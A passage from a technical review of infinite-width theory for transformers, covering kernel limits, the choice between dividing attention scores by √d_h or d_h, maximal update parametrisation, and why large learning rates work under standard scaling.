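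A separate experiment measured how sensitive the model is to its training data. With the attention step, small adversarial changes to MNIST images reversed the estimated effect of 28.9% of the most helpful training examples, compared with 3.3% without it. For two classes of CIFAR-10, the rates were similar, at 14.0% and 15.5%.

### Which tasks an infinite transformer can learn

Davidovich and Ringel use kernel regression to derive bounds on the tasks that infinitely wide transformers can learn. By their definition, a transformer captures a task if, after learning from a fixed number of examples up to size T_0, it needs only about log(T/T_0) more examples to solve most instances of any larger size T.

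The trained network's prediction is a weighted sum of kernel values between the new input and the training inputs. Each kernel value requires an average over random attention scores, which one can estimate by sampling tables of scores. Because the score covariance has a product form, each sample requires only multiplications of T × T matrices, which take on the order of T³ steps. The numbers of training examples and samples grow only like a power of log T. If the weights in the sum stay bounded, a captured task therefore has an algorithm that solves most instances in little more than T³ steps.

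The tighter upper bound, slightly above T², comes from replacing the kernel calculation with a finite network, whose forward pass takes on the order of T² steps. Davidovich and Ringel assume that the finite network approaches its limit fast enough. They derive such a rate for the average prediction under Bayesian training, but not for gradient flow or feature learning.

In Davidovich and Ringel's experiments, finite transformers captured sorting and induction, which means continuing a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. They also captured matching a three-token string, but only on average over random seeds. They failed on shortest paths, minimum cuts in graphs and context-free grammar parsing. Davidovich and Ringel attribute the parsing failure to the T² bound. The two graph problems require little enough computation to fall within the bound, yet even 40-layer networks failed on them.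 The researchers conjecture that the kernels favour much simpler functions than the bound permits.

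## Training that changes queries and keys

In the tangent-kernel regime, training hardly changes the attention patterns, but practitioners want heads to learn which tokens to attend to. At initialization, queries and keys are independent, so their dot product is of order √d_h. As heads learn this, training can align queries and keys, and their dot product can then reach order d_h.

### One gradient step on one score

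Take the query q of a token x and the key k of another token x′ of the same length, and let the coordinates of q and k start with variance 1. Let c be the derivative of the loss with respect to q · k. The gradient for W^Q is c k xᵀ, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns the query into

q + εk, with ε = −ηc|x|².

By the same calculation, the key becomes k + εq. The new dot product is

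(q + εk) · (k + εq) = (1 + ε²) q · k + ε(|q|² + |k|²).

The first term is still of order √d_h. But |q|² and |k|² are sums of squares, each close to d_h, so the second term is about 2εd_h. With ε = 0.1, each coordinate moves by only about a tenth of its usual size, but all these moves change the dot product in the same direction.

| Head dimension | Typical initial dot product | Change after one step | Change in score, divisor √d_h | Change in score, divisor d_h |
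|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 13 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 205 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| 16,384 | 128 | 3,277 | 25.6 | 0.2 |

Suppose a text has two uncorrelated tokens that start with equal attention weights, and the step raises only one token's score. With the standard divisor √d_h, that token's weight rises to 0.83 at head dimension 64 and to 0.998 at 1,024. With divisor d_h, it rises to 0.55 at any head dimension.

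Most transformers are trained with the Adam optimizer, which divides each entry of the gradient by its recent typical size. Its first step therefore uses little more than the signs of the entries, and the query moves along the signs of the key's coordinates. For Gaussian coordinates, these signs have a correlation of 0.80 with the coordinates, so the change in the dot product is still of order d_h.

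The table holds ε fixed as the head dimension grows. If ε instead shrinks like 0.8/√d_h, the standard score changes by 1.6 at every head dimension, but the coordinates of queries and keys move by only 0.1 at head dimension 64 and 0.006 at 16,384. The argument for dividing by d_h therefore depends on wanting these coordinates to move by a fixed amount as the head dimension grows.

### Maximal update parametrisation

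This requirement is part of the maximal update parametrisation (μP), which sets initial scales and learning rates so that every layer keeps learning features as the width grows. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) defines μP for transformers and includes the divisor d_h, on the grounds that training correlates queries with keys.

The paper also measured how much different quantities changed during the first four Adam steps. With standard scaling, the changes in attention scores and network outputs after one step grew with width, while the changes in word embeddings did not. Lowering the overall learning rate in wide models would control the scores, but the embeddings would then hardly learn. μP therefore gives different layers different learning rates. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) lists four differences between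 μP and standard scaling for Adam with weight decay.

| Quantity | Standard scaling | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the embeddings | 1/n | Constant |
| Learning rate of layer normalization | 1/n | Constant |
| Initial variance of the output weights | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Divisor of the scores | √d_h | d_h |

The learning rates of hidden and output weights scale like 1/n in both columns.

If training behaves the same way at every width, the best learning rate for a small model should also work for a large one. *Tensor Programs V* took the settings for a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters and width 4,096 from a search on a model with 40 million parameters and width 256. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings. The two runs also differed in how they represented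 positions and in numerical precision, so the settings may not explain the whole improvement. In tests on translation and on BERT, copying settings from a small model without μP made training diverge.

According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), researchers have since studied μP in transformers with up to 10 billion parameters. These studies mostly test μP as a whole, so they provide little evidence about the score divisor alone.

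### When the head dimension stays fixed

If a transformer grows only by adding heads of dimension 64, the two divisors are √64 = 8 and 64 at every width. Switching between them multiplies all scores by the same constant, which rescaling the key matrix can also do. The argument about growing head dimension therefore gives no reason to prefer either divisor in this case.

Standard practice has not changed much. The baseline in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) has width 2,048 and 32 heads of dimension 64, and it divides query-key dot products by √64.

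Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between standard scaling and μP. They trained language models of widths 128 to 2,048 for 10,000 steps, with head dimension 64. The embedding learning rate mattered most. With standard scaling, the loss curves were noisy and the fitted scaling law had about three times the error of the one fitted with μP. Giving the embeddings a constant learning rate removed most of this difference. Lowering the embedding learning rate in μP brought the instability back.

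The effect of the score divisor was less clear. Kalra and Barkeshli measured whether a mistake in the learning rate raises the loss more, relative to the remaining loss, as models widen. It did both when they added the divisor d_h to standard scaling and when they removed it from μP. Yet the learning rate transferred reliably under standard scaling with both the faster embeddings and the divisor d_h. Because the head dimension never changed, these runs compare two fixed score sizes, not two scaling laws. Each configuration had only one random seed.

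μP assumes a fixed number of training steps while the width goes to infinity. In compute-optimal training, the number of steps grows roughly like n², because the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent findings that transfer works mainly early in training unless one also adjusts weight decay.

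A fixed divisor also does not limit how far scores move over a long training run. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) identifies large changes in scores from step to step as a source of instability at high learning rates and proposes a method that limits them directly. In ordinary multi-head attention, the method performed slightly worse than QK norm, which rescales queries and keys to a fixed length before taking dot products. With head dimension 64 and coordinates of typical size 1, QK norm keeps scores between −8 and 8 after division by √64, unless the model learns a scale factor.

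### Unrolling training into more lines

Tensor programs can describe training as well as initialization. Suppose a hidden matrix W receives the vector h, and backpropagation returns the gradient g with respect to Wh. One step of gradient descent replaces W by W − ηghᵀ. When the updated matrix later multiplies a vector h′, the result is

Wh′ − η(h · h′) g.

The first term is a product with the initial matrix. The second is a multiple of a vector that the program has already computed. With suitable learning rates, the coefficient of that vector depends on the average (h · h′)/n, which converges to a constant. The program therefore does not have to include the trained matrix as a separate object. Each training step adds a forward pass, the derivative of the loss and a backward pass, all written in terms of the initial matrices and their transposes. For a fixed number of steps, the program has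 a fixed number of lines, so a master theorem that allows transposes gives its limit.

Yang and Hu developed this approach for feature learning in 2021 and used it to derive μP. *Tensor Programs V* illustrates the result with the linear network f(x) = (V · U)x, where x is a single number and U and V are vectors with n coordinates. The coordinates of U have variance 1. In standard scaling those of V have variance 1/n, and one step with learning rate 1 gives

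f(x) = (V · U + θ U · U + θ V · V + θ² U · V) x,

where θ depends on the error. Since U · U is close to n, the output grows with width. At width 1,000 with θ = 0.1 and x = 1, it is about 100. μP gives the coordinates of V variance 1/n² and uses learning rates 1/n for V and n for U. The two middle terms become θ(U · U)/n and θn(V · V), which both converge to θ, while V · U tends to zero. The output then converges to 0.2.

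Adam complicates the unrolling because it transforms each entry of the gradient separately. With several training examples, the gradient is a sum of products ghᵀ, but the transformed gradient is usually not a sum of a few such products. Yang and Littwin solved this in 2023 with an instruction that applies a nonlinear function to the entries of such matrices. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* describes their conclusion that μP is the only limit of this kind with maximal feature learning for Adam and similar optimizers.

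Scores with divisor √d_h do not fit into an unrolled program. Backpropagation violates an assumption of Sakai and colleagues' theorem because it reuses the query and key matrices, for example when it multiplies keys by the transpose of W^Q. After an update, the score also contains √d_h times an average such as |k|²/d_h. This term diverges unless the coefficient of the average shrinks fast enough. With divisor d_h, the difficulty disappears because the scores are averages at every step.

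### Which scalings let attention learn

Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, asked whether a different choice of learning rates would allow the standard divisor to be kept. They divided scores by d_h^α, with α between 1/2 and 1, and adjusted the scales so that training changes each score by the same amount at any head dimension. The orders of magnitude for α = 1/2 and α = 1 are as follows.

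| Divisor | Initial score | Change in a score | Change in a key or query coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| √d_h | 1 | 1 | 1/√d_h |
| d_h | 1/√d_h | 1 | 1 |

The first row corresponds to letting ε shrink like 1/√d_h in the one-step example. Attention learns in both cases if learning is measured by the scores. Bordelon and colleagues therefore argue that a layer can learn features even if the coordinates of its queries and keys don't move by a fixed amount.

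The standard divisor still fails in the limit because of the backward pass. With this divisor, the derivative of a score with respect to a token x is (W^Q)ᵀk/√d_h, and its coordinates have typical size 1/√n. In μP, the derivative of the network's output with respect to a token has coordinates of order 1/n along the other paths through the network. So once the derivative of the output with respect to a score is of order 1, the path through that score contributes √n times as much as the others. At width 1,024, the factor is about 32.

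This imbalance is absent at initialization. The output matrix W^O is then independent of the gradient that reaches it, so the output hardly responds to individual scores. For the same reason, the first step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) barely changes the scores. After two or more steps the correlation has built up, and the gradients diverge with the head dimension. Making W^Q and W^K smaller at initialization prevents this, but the initial scores are then of order 1/√d_h, as they are when the divisor is d_h. Bordelon and colleagues conclude from the size of the gradients, not from the alignment of queries and keys, that SGD has a stable limit at infinite head dimension only with the 1/d_h scaling.

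### Infinite head dimension

To describe training in the limit, Bordelon and colleagues use dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics that averages over all random initial weights. As in tensor programs, the coordinates of a vector become independent in the limit, and each follows a random process over the training steps. A coordinate of a key after t training steps has the form

k(t) = u_K(t) + Σ C(t, t′) q(t′),

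where the sum runs over earlier steps t′ and, in the full formula, also over tokens and training examples. The term u_K is Gaussian and comes from the initial weights. The sum comes from training and contains past queries, and the formula for queries contains past keys. The score is the expectation of k(t)q(t). In the one-step example, with independent initial values of variance 1, this expectation is 2ε = 0.2, in agreement with the last column of the first table.

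The coefficients C are the same for all heads, by induction over training steps. At initialization every score is zero in the limit, so all heads have the same attention weights and the same covariances of queries, keys and values. The next update depends only on these quantities and on averages over the whole network, so it preserves this symmetry between heads. The heads therefore learn the same attention pattern, and a layer with many heads does no more than a layer with one.

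At finite head dimension, the heads still start with different scores. With divisor d_h, the standard deviation of these initial scores is 0.125 at head dimension 64 and 0.088 at 128, and the result does not establish how fast training might amplify such differences over a long run. Bordelon and colleagues checked the effect in image transformers with 16 heads, trained for 2,500 steps on CIFAR-5M, a large set of synthetic images. The variance of scores across heads shrank like 1/d_h² with the divisor d_h, but did not shrink with √d_h. In an earlier experiment, Vyas and colleagues had also found that heads in μP transformers learn similar attention patterns.

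In the image experiment, the learning rate transferred about equally well across head dimensions with either divisor. A divergence rules out √d_h in the infinite limit, but it did not prevent transfer at these sizes.

### Infinitely many heads or layers

Heads can remain different if their number goes to infinity while the head dimension stays fixed. Each head then follows an independent random process, and the layer's output depends only on averages over heads. These averages converge to constants, so the network as a whole trains deterministically. This extends the many-head limit of Hron and colleagues from initialization to training with feature learning, although the coordinates of token vectors are generally no longer Gaussian. The limit exists for both divisors.

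The scores need not be Gaussian either. Bordelon and colleagues used head dimension 4 in some simulations, where the excess kurtosis of an initial score given the tokens is 6/4 = 1.5. As the number of heads H grew, the squared error in the initial token similarities fell like 1/H. Early in training, the squared distance between the outputs of finite models and an approximation of the limit also fell like 1/H, but later it fell more slowly with H.

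At infinite depth, the effect of training depends on the factor that multiplies each layer's output before the residual connection adds it. As at initialization, a factor of 1/√L for L layers leaves random noise in the limit, and a factor of 1/L removes it. With 1/√L, the weights in each layer change less as L grows. Updates to query and key weights change a score by an amount of order 1/√L, so in the limit attention patterns can change only when the token representations change. With 1/L, training still changes the weights inside attention layers in the limit, but without the noise the network starts with less structured token similarities.

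| Limit | Differences between heads | Learning of attention |
|---|---|---|
| d_h → ∞ | Vanish | All heads learn the same pattern |
| H → ∞ | Persist | Each head learns its own pattern |
| H and L → ∞, factor 1/√L | Persist | Query and key weights freeze |
| H and L → ∞, factor 1/L | Persist | Query and key weights learn |
| d_h and L → ∞, factor 1/√L | Vanish | Scores stay at zero |

In the last case, attention remains a plain average over tokens throughout training, although the network still learns features in other ways.

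These results assume SGD with a fixed number of steps, fixed batches and a fixed text length. Bordelon and colleagues give only scaling arguments for Adam.

They nevertheless used Adam for their language experiment. Starting from a model with 4 layers and 8 heads of dimension 8, they enlarged one dimension at a time, up to 128 heads, a head dimension of 128, or 64 layers, and trained for 10,000 steps on web text. Adding heads helped about equally with both divisors, though slightly more with √d_h. Increasing the head dimension helped much more with √d_h than with d_h, which fits the prediction that heads become redundant under d_h. Adding layers helped little. In this test, the scaling without a stable infinite limit gave the better models. A well-defined limit guarantees that training converges as models grow, but the limiting model may still be poor.

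### Averaging over heads and layers

*Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* studies another limit in which attention can learn. The dimension of the token vectors stays fixed while the number of heads H and the number of layers L go to infinity. The model divides the sum over heads by H, not √H, and scales each layer by 1/L. In the limit, each layer is an average over a probability distribution of heads, and the tokens change with depth according to a differential equation. Training changes the distribution of heads at each depth. This is the mean-field regime, in which individual heads can move far from their initial values.

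Each head in the model has a query matrix Q, a bias b and a value matrix V, but its key matrix is always the identity. A token x attends to a token y with score

(Qx + b) · y.

Fixing the key matrix doesn't restrict which functions the layer can compute, because one can absorb a key matrix into Q and b. But it does change training, because a gradient step on one matrix differs from a step on two matrices whose product determines the score. It also removes the mutual alignment of learned queries and keys. The model has no head dimension that goes to infinity, so we can't use it to choose between dividing scores by √d_h and by d_h.

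For the loss to fall exponentially to its global minimum, the initial loss must be small enough, and the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the value matrices must be positive definite at initialization.

To find out when attention has a positive definite tangent kernel, the authors, Barboni, Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré, assign to each text with tokens y_1, …, y_s the function

F(z) = log((exp(z · y_1) + … + exp(z · y_s))/s).

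The gradient of F at z = Qx + b is the average of the tokens under the attention weights of x. The kernel is positive definite if and only if no nontrivial linear combination of these functions, one for each training text, is affine (linear plus a constant). The condition fails, for example, if one text is a copy of another with the same vector added to every token, because the two functions then differ by a linear function. When the tokens are independent draws from a continuous distribution, such failures have probability zero.

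For texts with infinitely many tokens, F becomes the logarithm of an expectation. If the tokens of every text follow a Gaussian distribution, each F is a quadratic function. In dimension d there are only d(d + 1)/2 independent quadratic forms, so the condition fails when there are more Gaussian texts than that. The paper proves that the condition holds for several other families, including certain mixtures of two Gaussians.

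The positivity argument depends on the bias b, which is not part of standard attention. The theorem also assumes a small initial loss, which keeps training close to its starting point, so it guarantees convergence only where the heads do not need to move far.

### Why large learning rates work with standard scaling

Most large models use standard scaling with one learning rate for all layers, and infinite-width theory predicts their training poorly. In the theory, SGD becomes unstable if the learning rate shrinks more slowly than 1/n as the width n grows, and the features stop changing if it shrinks like 1/n. In practice, the best learning rate often shrinks only like 1/√n, and the features do change. From width 256 to 16,384, that reduces the learning rate by a factor of 8, rather than the factor of 64 that 1/n would give.

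Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, trace the discrepancy to the loss function. The instability begins in the output layer. Its weight update is the learning rate η times the error times the last hidden vector h, which adds η|h|² times the error to the output for the same h. Since |h|² is of order n, a learning rate of order 1/√n makes the output grow like √n.

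With squared loss, the error is the output minus the target, so a larger output can produce a larger error and a larger next update, which leads to divergence. Language models use cross-entropy loss, for which the error is the softmax of the outputs minus the target and always lies between −1 and 1. The outputs can therefore diverge while the gradients and hidden vectors stay bounded. Haas and colleagues proved this for fully connected networks trained by SGD, provided the learning rate shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. At exactly that rate, the hidden layers keep learning features at any width, while the input layer learns less as width grows.

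The experiments agree well with this account. In deep fully connected networks up to width 16,384, the largest stable learning rate fell like 1/√n with cross-entropy and like 1/n with squared loss. In language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, it fell like 1/√n under SGD. With Adam, the best learning rate also fell roughly like 1/√n. When Haas and colleagues removed the trainable parameters of layer normalization, it fell at a rate closer to 1/n. These parameters, like the embeddings, need a learning rate that does not shrink with width, so they raise the best overall rate. Kalra and Barkeshli found a similar conflict between layers when embeddings that learned slowly destabilized training.

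Another possible explanation was that weight updates and hidden vectors are less aligned in real networks than the theory assumes. Haas and colleagues measured this alignment in transformers over about 2,000 batches. It weakened somewhat during training but depended little on width, so it could not explain a factor of √n. This result may not hold for every architecture, since *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that in transformers that normalize their weights and hidden vectors, alignment in the output layer is clearly weaker than μP assumes.

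None of these measurements is of attention scores, and the explanation only partly applies to them. Attention weights also come from a softmax, so they stay between 0 and 1 however large the scores become. But a network that is confidently wrong still receives a large gradient from cross-entropy, while an attention head with very large scores receives almost none. The derivative of an attention weight A with respect to its own score is A(1 − A). In the first example, a single step at head dimension 1,024 produced a score difference of 6.4. In a two-token text, that difference reduces the derivative from 0.25 to 0.0017.
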